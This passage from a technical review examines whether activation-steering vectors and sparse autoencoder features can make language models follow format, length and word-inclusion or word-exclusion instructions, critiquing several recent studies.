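| No instruction, no steering | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Difference vector | 95.56 | 65.52 |
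| Best single feature | 92.22 | 81.61 |
| Written instruction | 80.00 | 70.11 |

The vector beats the written instruction for lowercase, which extends the earlier finding to a third model, but falls slightly short of it for capitals. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 90 and 87 prompts, so the vector's lead over the best lowercase feature is three responses, while the best feature for capitals leads the vector by 14. For JSON the order is reversed, and the gap is much larger. The best feature reached 43.9 percent, a second 25.61 percent and a third zero, even though the labels of the first two mention JSON.

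Xie used one layer, with a weight of 2 for the vector and 200 for the features. The weights are on different scales, and a different pair might have changed the ranking. The comparison shows that a single feature can be enough for casing, but not which method is better.

The labels were a poor guide to the features. One of the two lowercase features has a label about audio production, and the other has one about punctuation in conversation. The feature for capitals, according to its label, responds to rules and conditions in user agreements, which makes some sense because these agreements often print disclaimers in capitals. Xie therefore recommends treating the labels as a supplement rather than a definitive account.

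Each difference vector also contains much more than the corresponding feature. Their cosine similarity is about 0.5 for both kinds of casing and 0.45 for JSON. At 0.5, the feature's direction accounts for only a quarter of the vector's squared length. For lowercase, the other three quarters evidently add little, since the feature alone works nearly as well as the full vector.

Some of the remainder may be unrelated to the format. The vectors for lowercase and capitals have a similarity above 0.5, although they come from opposite instructions. Both instructions concern letter case, but in IFEval both also require the response to be in English, and this shared requirement would end up in both averages.

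For ten languages, Xie found that the features and the vectors worked about equally well in most cases. The evidence is weak because each language had fewer than 30 examples, and only half of those were available for testing. When the prompt named the language, one feature, labeled as being about data science tools, was among the five most active in all ten languages. Xie suggests that it may belong to a general pathway for following instructions, and treats it as irrelevant to producing any particular language.

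### Steering with a set of features

He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) conclude instead, in *SAIF*, that no single feature can capture an instruction and that steering needs a set of them. They tested steering toward translation into French, English and Chinese, as well as toward summaries and the use of specified keywords. For French, the feature most sensitive to the instruction never worked alone, and neither did one that responds to words such as "translate" and "French".

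Their method starts from six wordings of each instruction in several languages, and 800 pairs of inputs with and without the instruction. They varied the wording because a vector built from one sentence tended to encode that sentence and barely worked as a general instruction. They counted how often each feature was inactive without the instruction but active with it. They took the 15 features with the highest counts and added them at the model's last layer, each at its average strength in the examples with the instruction.

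Steering Gemma 2 2B with fewer than five features had almost no effect on translation into French. With 15 features, about a quarter of the responses followed the instruction completely, and with more than 15 the results got worse. A score that also counts partial success was 64 percent at the last layer and 33 percent one layer earlier, and the method did not work at earlier layers.

He and colleagues report a complete success rate of more than 30 percent across their tasks. They also say steering comes close to a written instruction on a more generous score that includes partial credit. That score means little here, because the grader, a small OpenAI model called GPT-4o-mini, gave partial credit to any response that contained keywords from the instruction without carrying it out. One such response begins "French Translation: Please translate the translation into French". Another response,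 which repeated "Translation" over and over, failed even by the generous score. In both cases steering conveyed the subject of the instruction, but the model did not carry the instruction out.

If Xie's casing results are right, He and colleagues' general conclusion is too strong, since a single feature was enough for casing. The two studies are hard to compare directly because their tasks, layers and steering strengths all differ. Translation is also much more complicated than changing the case of letters, because the model has to treat the user's text as material to work on, whereas a casing constraint leaves the request unchanged. We therefore can't infer from the *SAIF* results how well a set of features would do on JSON or most of the other IFEval formats.

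### A format or a first token?

A language model tends to continue a text in the language and format in which it began. If the first words of an answer are in German, the rest will probably be in German too, and an opening brace makes JSON more likely. A vector might therefore succeed only because it changes the first token, after which the model would produce the format without further steering. In that case, the vector would contain much less than a representation of the format.

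Xie tested this for JSON by adding "fastjson" to the prompt instead of using the vector. The word worked less well than the vector, and Xie concludes that the vector contains more information about JSON than its first token does. Adding "JSON" to the prompt gave 67.07 percent, which is also below the vector's result but well above that of the best single feature.

The conclusion is plausible, but the test does not rule out a simpler explanation. The added word appears in the prompt only once, whereas the vector is applied at every token. The vector might encode only a preference for JSON-like tokens and still outperform the word because it is applied repeatedly. A better comparison would steer only the first token, or supply the first token and steer only the later ones.

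Xie's experiments on arithmetic show that a first token can account for nearly all of a vector's effect. They used the version of Gemma 2 9B without chat training and a vector for step-by-step reasoning, derived from prompts with and without worked examples. The steered responses consistently began with "First". On GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems, the vector raised the share of responses containing the correct answer from 22.4 to 58.7 percent, and the word "First" without the vector raised it to 58.2 percent. On SVAMP, a set of simpler problems, the share fell from 64.7 percent to 56.0 with the vector and to 57.4 with the word. Since the word alone reproduced both the gain and the loss, the vector probably did little else. Reasoning is not a format constraint, but this vector came from the same kind of subtraction as format vectors.

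A steering vector can also be tied to particular tokens in a way that is harder to see. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by building vectors from questions with lettered answers and then giving the letters new meanings. On a dataset of judgements about social norms, a vector built with contrastive activation addition, the method of Panickssery and colleagues, mostly kept favouring the old letter over the answer it had stood for. The effect appeared mainly at later layers, and a component with 15.4 percent of the vector's squared length preserved 96.3 percent of the effect. On another dataset of social judgements, however, the vectors favoured the original answer's meaning more than its letter.

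This result does not carry over directly to JSON, because no single letter stands for that format. But it shows why a vector's success in the setting where it was built can be ambiguous, and why steering at late layers calls for extra suspicion. Xie steered about three quarters of the way through the model, and He and colleagues steered at the very end, where little or no processing remains before the model chooses a token.

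The ban on commas is probably the best evidence against a pure first-token explanation. An answer without commas can begin with almost any word, so no opening would commit the model to avoiding them. Yet the search by Stolfo and colleagues found a layer at which this vector helped in all four models. The vector could still work by making commas less likely at each step, without representing the instruction in any richer sense. An effect at each step is enough for this constraint, and also for the one on capitals, since every piece of every word has to be in capitals.

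The distinction matters more for JSON, because a valid response needs different tokens at different points. The vector is the same at every token, so if Xie's pass rate remains high under a strict check, the model itself must be keeping track of open braces and quotation marks. The vector would then act as a signal to write JSON, and the model would use its own knowledge of the format to get the syntax right.

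### Vectors from chat-trained models in base models

If a vector relies on abilities the model already has, it might also work in a base model, which has been trained to predict text from many sources but not to follow instructions. Developers then train the base model to follow instructions through instruction tuning, a shorter stage that uses examples of requests and good responses. Stolfo and colleagues computed format vectors in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and added them to the corresponding base models.

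The vectors taken from the tuned models improved response format in both base models, whether or not the prompt contained the instruction. In the 2B base model, they worked better in both settings than vectors computed from that model itself. The researchers did not report such a consistent advantage for the 9B model. A vector for concise answers, also taken from the tuned 9B model, shortened the base model's responses more as the researchers increased its weight.

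For this to work, the later layers of the base model must respond to the borrowed direction in roughly the same way as those of the tuned model. Instruction tuning cannot have created that response, because the base model has not been through it. A model probably learns during its first training how to continue a text in a given format, and comes to represent that format with an internal direction. Tuning would then mainly teach it to set that direction when a user asks for the format. This agrees with earlier research finding that tuning changes a model's weights very little and strengthens existing mechanisms, which Stolfo and colleagues cite as their reason for trying the transfer.

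It would also explain why vectors borrowed from the tuned model can work better than the base model's own. A base model often fails to follow the instruction, so the difference between its activations with and without it may be faint or inconsistent. A tuned model follows the instruction more often, so its average difference should be cleaner. The result is somewhat more impressive because the prompts for the two models end in different tokens.

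All these transfers were between two versions of the same model, with the same number of layers and nearly the same weights. Unrelated models would not normally use the same positions in a vector for the same purpose, even if their vectors had the same length. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that transfer between different architectures or sizes might require learning a translation from one model's activations to the other's, which they leave for future work.

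## Can a vector set the length of a response?

A vector can shorten or lengthen a model's answers by varying amounts. The published tests do not show that a vector made by subtraction can, on its own, impose a limit such as "at most three sentences."

### Conciseness and verbosity

Stolfo and colleagues judged it impractical to compute a vector for every possible length limit, so they targeted two general qualities, conciseness and verbosity. They appended phrases such as "The answer should be brief" or "Provide a long answer" to the base queries. None of these examples contains a number, so their average does not represent any particular limit.

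To test the conciseness vector, they had Phi-3 answer 50 base queries without any length instruction and added the vector at layer 12 with several weights. Higher weights gave shorter responses. Their published example is a request for a film plot that involves a dream, fist fighting and superpowers:

| Weight c | Words | Sentences | Words per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 324 | 15 | 22 |
| 5 | 228 | 9 | 25 |
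| 10 | 203 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 | 81 | 3 | 27 |
| 40 | 23 | 1 | 23 |

The word count falls at every step, but unevenly. The step from 5 to 10 removes 25 words, and the step from 10 to 20 removes 122. The sentence count rises from 9 to 10 before it drops to 3.

The model shortens the story by writing fewer sentences of about the same length. It also doesn't truncate the original story. The hero is Alex at weight 0, Leo at 5, Elara at 10 and Lila at 20, and the single sentence at weight 40 still has a dream, a fight, a superpower and an ending. At least in this example, the vector seems to affect how much the model plans to write, not only where it stops.

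With the verbosity vector, responses to the same 50 queries got longer as the weight increased. The shortening is therefore unlikely to be just the damage that any large addition to the activations would cause.

Length alone is a poor measure of success, however, because a model that gets stuck repeating itself also produces a long response. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) steers the length of a model's step-by-step reasoning with a vector derived from pairs of verbose and terse texts. Steering toward verbosity can make failures more frequent, and the failed texts can be disproportionately long, so the paper excludes failures from the length measurement and counts them separately. Stolfo and colleagues report no such count for their verbosity vector, and some of the extra length may be repetition.

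Very short responses can be failures too. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) gives an example in which the system prompt sets a limit of fewer than 5 words and the user asks for at least 30. The vector came from conflicts between the system and user roles, not from a length instruction, but it also shortened the answer. At strength 5, the model wrote a long description of Beijing, and at 7 a noticeably shorter one. At 8 it wrote "I'm excited and happy to provide a detailed answer!", and at 10 the text was incoherent. The output at strength 8 gives no information and, at nine words, still exceeds the system prompt's limit.

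### A tendency and a counted limit

To write exactly three sentences, a model has to continue after the first and second and stop after the third. A vector that only makes stopping more likely does so after all three sentences.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose a model stops with probability p at the end of each sentence. Its responses then average 1/p sentences, so p = 1/3 gives an average of three. But the chance of exactly three is only

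(2/3) × (2/3) × (1/3) = 4/27, or about 15 percent.

A third of the responses end after one sentence, and 30 percent are longer than three. Raising p to 0.63 would keep 95 percent of responses within "at most three sentences", but the average response would be only 1.6 sentences long. A vector that only makes responses tend to be short can therefore keep them within an upper limit reliably only if most of them are well below it.

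The models in these experiments always output the most probable token, so response length varies with the request and not by chance. One weight will still produce different sentence counts for different requests, and Stolfo and colleagues acknowledge that weights and sentence counts have no one-to-one mapping. At weight 20, the film plot has 81 words and would meet a limit of "under 100 words", but neither the vector nor the weight encodes that limit. A developer could measure typical lengths at each weight and choose a weight from those, but this would only set an average for one model and one kind of request, and wouldn't guarantee the length of any single response.

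A vector could do better if it supplied the limit and left the counting to the model. Models seem to have a running count available. In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to predict, from a model's activations, how many tokens it had written so far. With the attention output of the second layer in Llama 2 7B, the predictions explained at least 95 percent of the variation in that number. This is not very surprising, since a transformer needs to represent the order of its tokens anyway.

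Moon and colleagues also looked for the individual numbers in this attention output that best predicted the count, and multiplied them by various factors while the model shortened a sentence. Negative factors made the summaries longer. Positive factors made them shorter when the prompt stated the length of the original, the number of tokens to keep and the number to delete, but not when it stated only the number to delete or no length at all. The intervention may therefore strengthen numerical information already in the prompt. The conciseness vector does not need this information, but it cannot be used to set a specific length.

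### Tests with the number in the prompt

Stolfo and colleagues tested numerical limits only with the limit written in the prompt. They asked for at most n sentences on 200 base queries, with n from 1 to 5, and added the conciseness vector with a weight of 20. At all five values of n, Phi-3 kept to the limit significantly more often with the vector than without it.

The same vector and weight were used for every limit, so steering cannot have conveyed which limit applied. It could still work because shortening responses improves compliance with any maximum, and a one-sentence answer satisfies all five limits. With the limit of five sentences, responses became shorter overall but still varied in length, without becoming extremely short. Steering of this kind is useful for enforcing a maximum length, though the responses lose some detail.

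An exact count is a harder test, since a response can also fail by being too short. They computed a separate vector for each of five sentence counts from instructions such as "Answer using 4 sentences", and again used layer 12 and a weight of 20. Compliance improved significantly for four of the five counts. When the prompt asked for four sentences, steering moved the lengths closer to four and produced a sharper peak at that count.

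General shortening explains this result less well, although it could contribute if the unsteered responses were mostly too long. The larger problem is that the prompt still included the requested number of sentences. The vector for four sentences may encode the number four, or it may only make the model follow the number in the prompt more closely. In the second case, the vectors for two and four sentences would be interchangeable.

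Two experiments could distinguish between these explanations. One would add the four-sentence vector to a request with no length limit and count the sentences in the responses. The other would add it to a request for two sentences and check whether the responses move toward four. Stolfo and colleagues report neither experiment, so their results do not establish that an exact-length vector encodes a specific number of sentences.

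Xie later tested exact counts in the chat-trained Gemma 2 9B, again with the instruction in the prompt. Xie apparently made the two sets of prompts by changing requests for a minimum or a maximum into requests for an exact count. The table gives the percentage of responses with the right number of sentences.

| Sentences requested | Former minimum: instruction only | Former minimum: with vector | Former maximum: instruction only | Former maximum: with vector |
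|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.1 | 74.4 | 72.7 | 77.3 |
| 2 | 60.5 | 67.4 | 72.7 | 70.5 |
| 3 | 58.1 | 60.5 | 65.9 | 72.7 |
| 4 | 51.2 | 51.2 | 65.9 | 65.9 |

The percentages are consistent with sets of 43 and 44 prompts. If those were the sizes, the vector never gained more than three responses in any comparison, and it lost one for two sentences in the second set. Over all eight comparisons it gained nine responses out of 348, too few to count as replicating the improvement in Phi-3. Part of the reason may be that Xie steered at layer 31 of 42, whereas Stolfo and colleagues used layer 16 for length in the same model. By layer 31, the model may already have done much of the processing that turns a length instruction into a shorter answer.

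The sparse autoencoder features that Xie recorded also suggest that the number is only weakly represented at this layer. With a length instruction, the ten most active features were the same for two sentences as for three, in a slightly different order, and seven of them were also among the top ten for one sentence. These features seem to respond much more to the presence of a length instruction than to the number in it. The number might still affect how active each feature is, or appear in weaker features outside the top ten.

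No single feature resembles the difference vector for length either. Xie reports a cosine similarity of about 0.1, far lower than for JSON and letter case, so the feature's direction accounts for only about 1 percent of the vector's squared norm. In most comparisons, steering with single features changed the pass rates only slightly.

### Do the vectors lie in order of length?

The best sign that the exact-length vectors differ from one another is a t-SNE plot of the activation differences for individual prompt pairs at layer 12 of Phi-3. The plot includes the instructions for one to five sentences and the general ones for conciseness and verbosity. The points for concise answers lie at one end and those for more than two sentences at the other, and Stolfo and colleagues describe a clear linear trend between them.

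The points for "Be concise" lie at the short end even though the instruction contains no number, so the arrangement probably reflects more than the digits in the prompts. But a model may also represent the numbers one to five in order whenever it reads them, whatever they count, so the plot can't show whether the order reflects the written number or the intended length.

The t-SNE plot is also weak evidence about spacing, because t-SNE preserves neighbours better than distances. It supports the claim that instructions for similar lengths change the activations in similar ways, but it does not show that adding a fixed amount along one direction would lengthen a response from two sentences to three.

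Linear probes give stronger, more direct evidence that models represent length on a scale. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the number of tokens remaining in a response. One probe used only the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. For Llama 3.1 8B on the GSM8K word problems, its predictions of the total length were off by 42 tokens on average, compared with 59 for always guessing the median. When the prompt asked the model to count down from a given number, the error was 5 tokens, compared with 150 for the median.

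Across three models, probes trained on counting tasks did not beat the median guess on ordinary questions in any of 22 comparisons, while probes trained on ordinary questions beat it on counting tasks in 10 of 18. A model may therefore represent a length set by the prompt somewhat differently from the expected length of an ordinary answer, but the difference in results could also come from how the probes learned.

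Merzouk and colleagues then added the probe's direction at layer 24 while Llama 3.1 8B answered 1,319 GSM8K problems. The mean length was 227 tokens without steering, and it rose steadily from 155 at a weight of −8 to 283 at +8. Steering at earlier layers worked badly. At layer 8, a weight of +4 shortened the responses, and at layer 16 the same weight made most of them run until the 1,024-token cutoff.

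They chose the layer and the range of weights after seeing these results, and they did not compare the probe's direction with a random one, so it is unclear how specific the effect is to that direction. They also did not measure whether the answers remained correct. Even if the effect is real, it is only another form of graded control. The probe was trained on exact token counts, and adding its direction changed the average length, but they did not test whether a chosen weight adds a chosen number of tokens.

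### A trained vector for a numerical range

One successful method puts a numerical limit into a single vector, but it trains the vector instead of computing it by subtraction. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, trained artificial input tokens to replace written instructions. Each token is one vector, placed after the request as if it were another word. The instructions specified a response's length in words (10 to 50, 50 to 70, 70 to 90 or 90 to 120), number of sentences, language or letter case.

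For each instruction, they used 50,000 prompts and up to ten different wordings. A frozen copy of the model received the written instruction, and an identical copy received the new token instead. Training adjusted only the token's vector, so that the second copy's predictions would match the first copy's at every token of the answer.

They then tested the tokens without the written instruction. These are the percentages of responses that passed, averaged over all the instructions:

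| Model | Written instruction | Trained token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 92.0 | 93.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 90.4 | 91.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 93.2 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 91.7 | 92.0 |

These averages do not show the result for length separately. But if each instruction counts equally, the tokens for the four word ranges succeeded well over half the time, even if every failure came from those ranges. Tokens that only made responses shorter could hardly have hit both 50 to 70 words and 90 to 120 that often.

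Radevski and colleagues also found that the existing tokens most similar to the new length tokens are digits from the limits, such as "50" and "70". This similarity is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each new token started as the average of the vectors for the words in its instruction, including those digits.

The trained tokens work, so one vector can hold a numerical limit, but how the vector enters the model also matters. A steering token occupies its own position in the input, so later tokens can draw on it through attention at every layer, much as they would draw on a written "50 to 70 words". The model can then combine the limit with its own running count. The vectors of Stolfo and colleagues instead enter at one layer and push every token the same way. Heyman and Vandeputte found that written instructions have uneven effects, so a written length limit probably acts most strongly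 where the model might stop, such as the end of a sentence.

Training also tests the vector against the answers it should produce, while subtraction records any difference between two prompts. A better comparison would be to train a vector at a single middle layer on the same word ranges and add it at every token. If this vector matched the steering tokens, subtraction would be the weakness. If it failed, the more likely cause would be adding the same vector at every token.

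## Can a vector make a model use or avoid a given word?

Adding a vector computed from a request to include a word makes a model use that word more often, and subtracting the vector makes the model use the word less. A vector computed from an instruction not to use the word is a much less dependable way to avoid it, because adding that vector often makes the word more likely.

### A separate vector for each word

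Stolfo and colleagues compute a separate vector for each word, because averaging over requests for different words would lose the information about which word was requested, just as it loses the set phrase at the end of a response. The model reads 20 base queries, each with and without a request for the word, and doesn't have to answer any of them, so a developer could compute the vector for a new word on the spot.

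These queries usually have nothing to do with the word, which can weaken the vector. The word's relevance to the request also matters when the vector is in use. The model always picks the token with the highest score, so a vector can insert a word only if it raises the word's score above every other token's at some point in the response. Suppose it adds 5 points to the word's score. In an answer about Messi, "goal" will often be within 5 points of the leading token, but "chromosome" might trail by 15 points throughout. A weight large enough to insert "chromosome" somewhere could also insert it in many places where it makes no sense, so no single weight is right for all words.

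The validation data may understate this difficulty, because GPT-4o chose words that were likely to appear in the answers. Such words are easy to include, so a weight that works on them may be too low for an unlikely word. They are harder to exclude, since the model has to avoid words it would naturally use.

The inclusion test uses 86 prompts from IFEval. Many of the original prompts list several keywords, and Stolfo and colleagues split these into prompts with one keyword each, so some of the 86 share the same request. In both models tested, Phi-3 and Gemma 2 2B, the vectors raised the share of responses containing the keyword, whether or not the prompt asked for the keyword. Stolfo and colleagues call the increase notable but give no percentages in the text.

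The result without the written instruction is more informative, because only the vector can account for it. The test is lenient, because a response passes if the word appears anywhere in it, even just once and even where it makes no sense.

### Vectors computed from bans

For exclusion, Stolfo and colleagues first followed the same procedure with instructions such as "ensure the word w does not appear in the answer". They then used vocabulary projection to see which tokens the resulting vectors made more likely. These are some of their examples from layer 30 of Phi-3:

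| Word in the ban | Tokens with the highest scores |
|---|---|
| fish | "fish", "Fish", "aqu", "marine" |
| Europe | "European", "europé", "Europe" |
| chromosomes | "chrom", "engl", "genom" |
| water vapor | "water", "Water", "agua" |
| adult | "youth", "Youth", "Child", "Children" |
| hypothesis | "instead", "engl", "invece" |

In seven of the nine published examples, the vector promotes the unwanted word, a piece of it or a closely related word. The exceptions are "adult" and "hypothesis". The vector for "hypothesis" promotes "instead" in English and Italian, which looks like the start of a substitution. The vector for "adult" promotes words referring to young people, which could also be substitutes or just words that often appear near "adult". Nine examples are too few to show how common such exceptions are.

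Vocabulary projection can mislead, but less so at layer 30 of 32, where little processing remains. A steering comparison on the validation prompts supports the same conclusion. Subtracting the inclusion vector kept the word out more often than adding the exclusion vector, and produced fewer abnormally predictable responses. The comparison shows that subtraction is the better method, but not how often adding an exclusion vector makes a word more frequent than it would be without steering.

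On 117 test prompts, subtracting the inclusion vectors significantly reduced the use of unwanted words, whether or not the prompt also told the model to avoid them. A stronger subtraction removes more of these words but gradually lowers the quality of the answers. In Phi-3, the method also works in combination with the vector for lowercase text.

The published example is a question about the steps for documenting a "GM" in the business software SAP, with the added instruction "Do not use the word step." Without steering, Phi-3 or Gemma wrote "By following these steps", and with steering it wrote "By following this comprehensive guide". The steered phrase reads naturally, with no gap where "steps" would have been. However, the unsteered excerpt contains only the plural, so it breaks the ban only if "steps" counts as "step".

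Subtracting the inclusion vector may mainly lower the word's score directly, rather than act like an instruction to avoid the word. Stolfo and colleagues steer for exclusion at layer 28 of 32 in Phi-3 and layer 22 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, which are late enough that this could be the main effect. A developer can lower the score without a vector, by subtracting a fixed amount from the score of the word's tokens before the model picks one. Comparing the two methods would show whether the vector does anything more, such as lead to a better choice of alternative. The vector might also do more harm, because if the inclusion vector for "water vapor" promotes "water" as strongly as the exclusion vector does, subtracting it will discourage "water" as well.

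### Why a ban can resemble a request

Simple vector algebra offers an explanation. Let b be the activation for a base query. Both "use the word fish" and "do not use the word fish" name the word, and the model has to represent it in either case. Call the change that the two instructions share m, for mention. A request adds a further change r, and a ban adds a different one, f. The activations are then

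with the request: b + m + r

with the ban: b + m + f

and subtracting b leaves the two vectors

inclusion: m + r

exclusion: m + f

Suppose m raises the score of the word "fish" by 5 points, r raises it by 2 more and f lowers it by 3. The inclusion vector raises the score by 7, and the exclusion vector still raises it by 2, because the ban only partly cancels the mention. Subtracting the inclusion vector lowers the score by 7. If f lowered the score by 6 instead, the exclusion vector would lower it by 1, as it may for words like "adult".

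This is an interpretation, since Stolfo and colleagues did not separate the vectors into these parts, and real activations may not add up so neatly. An experiment could test its predictions. The inclusion and exclusion vectors for the same word should point in similar directions. A sentence that mentions fish without asking for anything should also yield a vector that promotes "fish". Subtracting the inclusion vector from the exclusion vector should remove the mention and leave f − r, the difference between a ban and a request.

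The choice of base queries may add to the problem. Most of the 20 queries for each word would get answers without that word anyway. If the model would never have used "fish" in its answer, an instruction to avoid the word gives it nothing to suppress, so f may be close to zero. Queries whose answers would normally contain the word might produce a better exclusion vector.

### What a written ban does inside the model

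Research on written bans gives some support to this account. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured how often Qwen 2.5 7B breaks a ban on the most natural answer to a question. Each of the 2,500 prompts calls for a single word, such as the name of France's capital, and the ban forbids that word. Rana first measured how likely the model was to give the word without the ban, then sampled 16 answers to each prompt with the ban in place.

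| Probability of the word without the ban | Prompts | Answers that break the ban (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9 |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 43.9 |

A ban therefore fails most often when it is most needed, though the model still avoids the word more than half the time in the last group. The task is harder than most real requests because a one-word answer leaves no room to rephrase. The word's initial probability predicts the average failure rate much better than it predicts the result for any single prompt.

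To study the failures, Rana took the model's most probable answer to each prompt, which broke the ban in 624 cases. In 39.9 percent of these, the ban lowered the word's probability by more than 0.1 but not by enough to prevent its use, which Rana calls override. In 27.2 percent, the ban raised the probability, which Rana calls priming. In the remaining third, the probability stayed the same or fell only slightly. The probability also rose in 12.8 percent of the prompts where the model obeyed, so priming does not always lead to failure.

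Priming is typical of the failures in which the word was unlikely to begin with. Among prompts where the word's initial probability was below 0.2, the ban raised that probability by 0.41 on average in the 62 failures. In the 942 successes it lowered the probability by only 0.02, because it was already low. Stolfo and colleagues computed their exclusion vectors in a similar situation, with words that the answer would not have contained anyway. However, such failures are rare, so they do not explain on their own why the average vector promotes the word.

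Rana also looked for the layers responsible. Projecting the activations onto the vocabulary at each of the 28 layers shows almost no sign of the word until layer 22, counting from 0. From there to the last layer, attention tends to lower the word's score, while the feed-forward networks, the parts of each layer that transform every token separately, raise it. On the prompts with an initial probability of at least 0.8, these were the contributions of the last layer under the ban:

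| Outcome | Feed-forward network | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| The model obeys | +9.7 | −1.2 |
| The model breaks the ban | +12.4 | −0.8 |

Without the ban, the two groups had nearly identical contributions, so the difference arises from how the model processes the ban. Part of the difference follows from how the groups are defined, since a failure requires the banned word to end up with a high score. But in both groups, the last layer's feed-forward block raises the word's score substantially. The model avoids the word when this increase is smaller and other tokens score higher.

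In the experiment most relevant to steering, Rana copied activations between runs. For 250 prompts, half of them failures, the model read the prompt with the ban, and Rana replaced its last-token activation at one layer with the one from the prompt without the ban. This raised the word's probability by up to 0.38 in the successes, where the ban had been suppressing the word, and lowered it by up to 0.15 in the failures, where the ban had been promoting it. The average effect in the failures was probably negative because the sample contained an unusually large share of failures with low initial probability, where priming is common.

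Swapping in the activation from the prompt without the ban is the same as subtracting the difference between the two activations, and an exclusion vector is an average of such differences. In Qwen, the difference therefore had the intended sign on prompts where the ban worked and the opposite sign, on average, where it failed. The pairs that Stolfo and colleagues averaged may include both kinds. An exclusion vector computed only from successful bans on words that the model would otherwise have used might not need subtraction. The evidence for this is indirect, because Rana's experiment uses one-word answers, where the next token determines whether the model obeys the ban, whereas an exclusion vector has to act throughout a long response.

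### Does a ban remove the word from the model's activations?

If a ban and a request share a large component, it should be possible to detect the banned word in the activations even when the model obeys. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, tested this with probes. The title refers to a finding in psychology that people who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of it more. The tests covered 17 concepts, among them white bears, knives and passwords, and 136 requests, each in five versions. For the request to describe an arctic environment, the versions were:

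- the request alone;
- the request with "Include white bear in the description";
- the request with "Do not mention white bear";
- the request with a ban on a description of the animal that does not name it;
- the request with a ban on something unrelated, such as flowers.

The probes gave each prompt a score between 0 and 1 for how clearly the concept was present. At layer 16, in the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, the average score was 0.26 for the request alone, 0.83 with the ban and 0.90 with the plain mention. These scores come from the tokens associated with the concept, where it should be easy to detect.

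The indirect ban is a better test, because the prompt never names the concept. Averaged over all tokens and layers, the probe scores were:

| Model | Request alone | Indirect ban | Plain mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

The concept is still recoverable after a ban, but less so than after a plain mention, so the comparison with white bears only partly fits. Ramnauth and Scassellati say that the stronger version, in which a ban makes the concept more prominent than a mention does, did not hold consistently. The order changes in a few places. At the last token of layer 3, the score was 0.67 with the direct ban, 0.37 with the mention and 0.39 for the request alone. Word order may explain this, because the ban ends with the words "white bear" while the mention ends with "in the description",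 so in the early layers the last token has a nearer source for the concept in the ban.

At the last token, the traces of a ban also fade in later layers, while those of a plain mention stay strong. This complicates the algebraic explanation, in which a ban and a request contain the same m. In Llama, a ban may leave a smaller m at the token that exclusion vectors come from, but the vector would still promote the word if f were even smaller than that m.

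A probe shows only that the information is present, so Ramnauth and Scassellati also checked whether the banned concept influenced the text. They measured how similar each response was in meaning to the concept. The average similarity was 0.275 for the request alone and 0.284 with the direct ban, a small increase they interpret as leakage. But it was higher still, at 0.299, with a ban on something unrelated. The increase may therefore come from adding any ban, and compared with an unrelated ban, the direct ban seems to have moved the text slightly away from the concept.

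They also report that no response under the direct ban named the concept, compared with 10 percent for the request alone. The zero may overstate how well the ban worked, because they excluded responses that broke a ban, and only 375 of 408 responses remain in that condition. If the other 33 named the concept, the true rate was about 8 percent.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, report a stronger effect, in which banning a word makes it more likely. They tested nine open models on 5,000 prompts, each with a topic, an instruction not to mention a word, and then up to 1,024 tokens of other text. This text was related to the topic, was grammatical but nearly empty of content, or repeated what had come before. The probability of the banned word as the next token was highest soon after the ban and fell as the text in between grew longer. They also disabled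 attention heads one at a time in Llama 3 8B, and attribute at least 80 percent of the effect to 15 to 20 heads, mostly in the middle layers.

The comparison behind this result is weak, however. Mann and colleagues measure the increase against the same kind of prompt with the longest text after the ban, not against a prompt with no ban. Any word becomes more likely for a while after it appears, so the effect of a neutral mention might fade in the same way. Several of the models, including GPT-2 Small, also have no chat training and may not treat the ban as an instruction. The results are consistent with a mention component that promotes the word, but they cannot show that the word "not" adds to the increase.

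The pattern also differs between models. Mann and colleagues conclude that text related to the topic causes the largest increase, but by their measure of the total increase, it does so in only five of the nine models. In Bloom 560M, repetition had a slightly larger effect, and GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two largest models, showed almost no increase of any kind.

### The search for a general feature

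Each inclusion vector is specific to its word, but a model might also have a general representation of the instruction to include a word. Xie looked for one among the sparse autoencoder features of Gemma 2 9B and didn't find it. At layer 31, the ten most active features were almost the same with and without a word-inclusion instruction, and their activity barely differed. Several are labeled as concerning programming or health terminology, and they are also among the most active features for prompts about letter case, with or without the instruction. Using the same comparison for JSON and letter case, Xie had found new features that could steer the model. Xie concludes that no single feature strongly encodes word inclusion.

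The result is evidence against a strong general feature for word inclusion, at least at this layer, but much weaker evidence against features for particular words. Xie's method counts which features are most active across all the prompts, and each prompt may ask for a different word. A feature for "fish" would newly appear only in the prompts that ask for that word, so it would drop out of the pooled list. The method also considers only the most active features, and a word's feature might rank lower at the last token. Repeating the comparison separately for each word, as Stolfo and colleagues do with their vectors, would be a fairer test.

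### Building a word vector without naming the word

The sign problem would not arise in the same way if the prompts never contained the word. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) builds such vectors from clues, as in a guessing game. To steer from "treasury" to "bank", one prompt asks the model to guess a word from the clues "money, finance, teller, account", and the other from "money, finance, bonds, reserve". The subtraction should cancel the shared clues and leave the difference between the two words. Neither prompt contains its answer, so the vector can't come from a copy of the word in the text.

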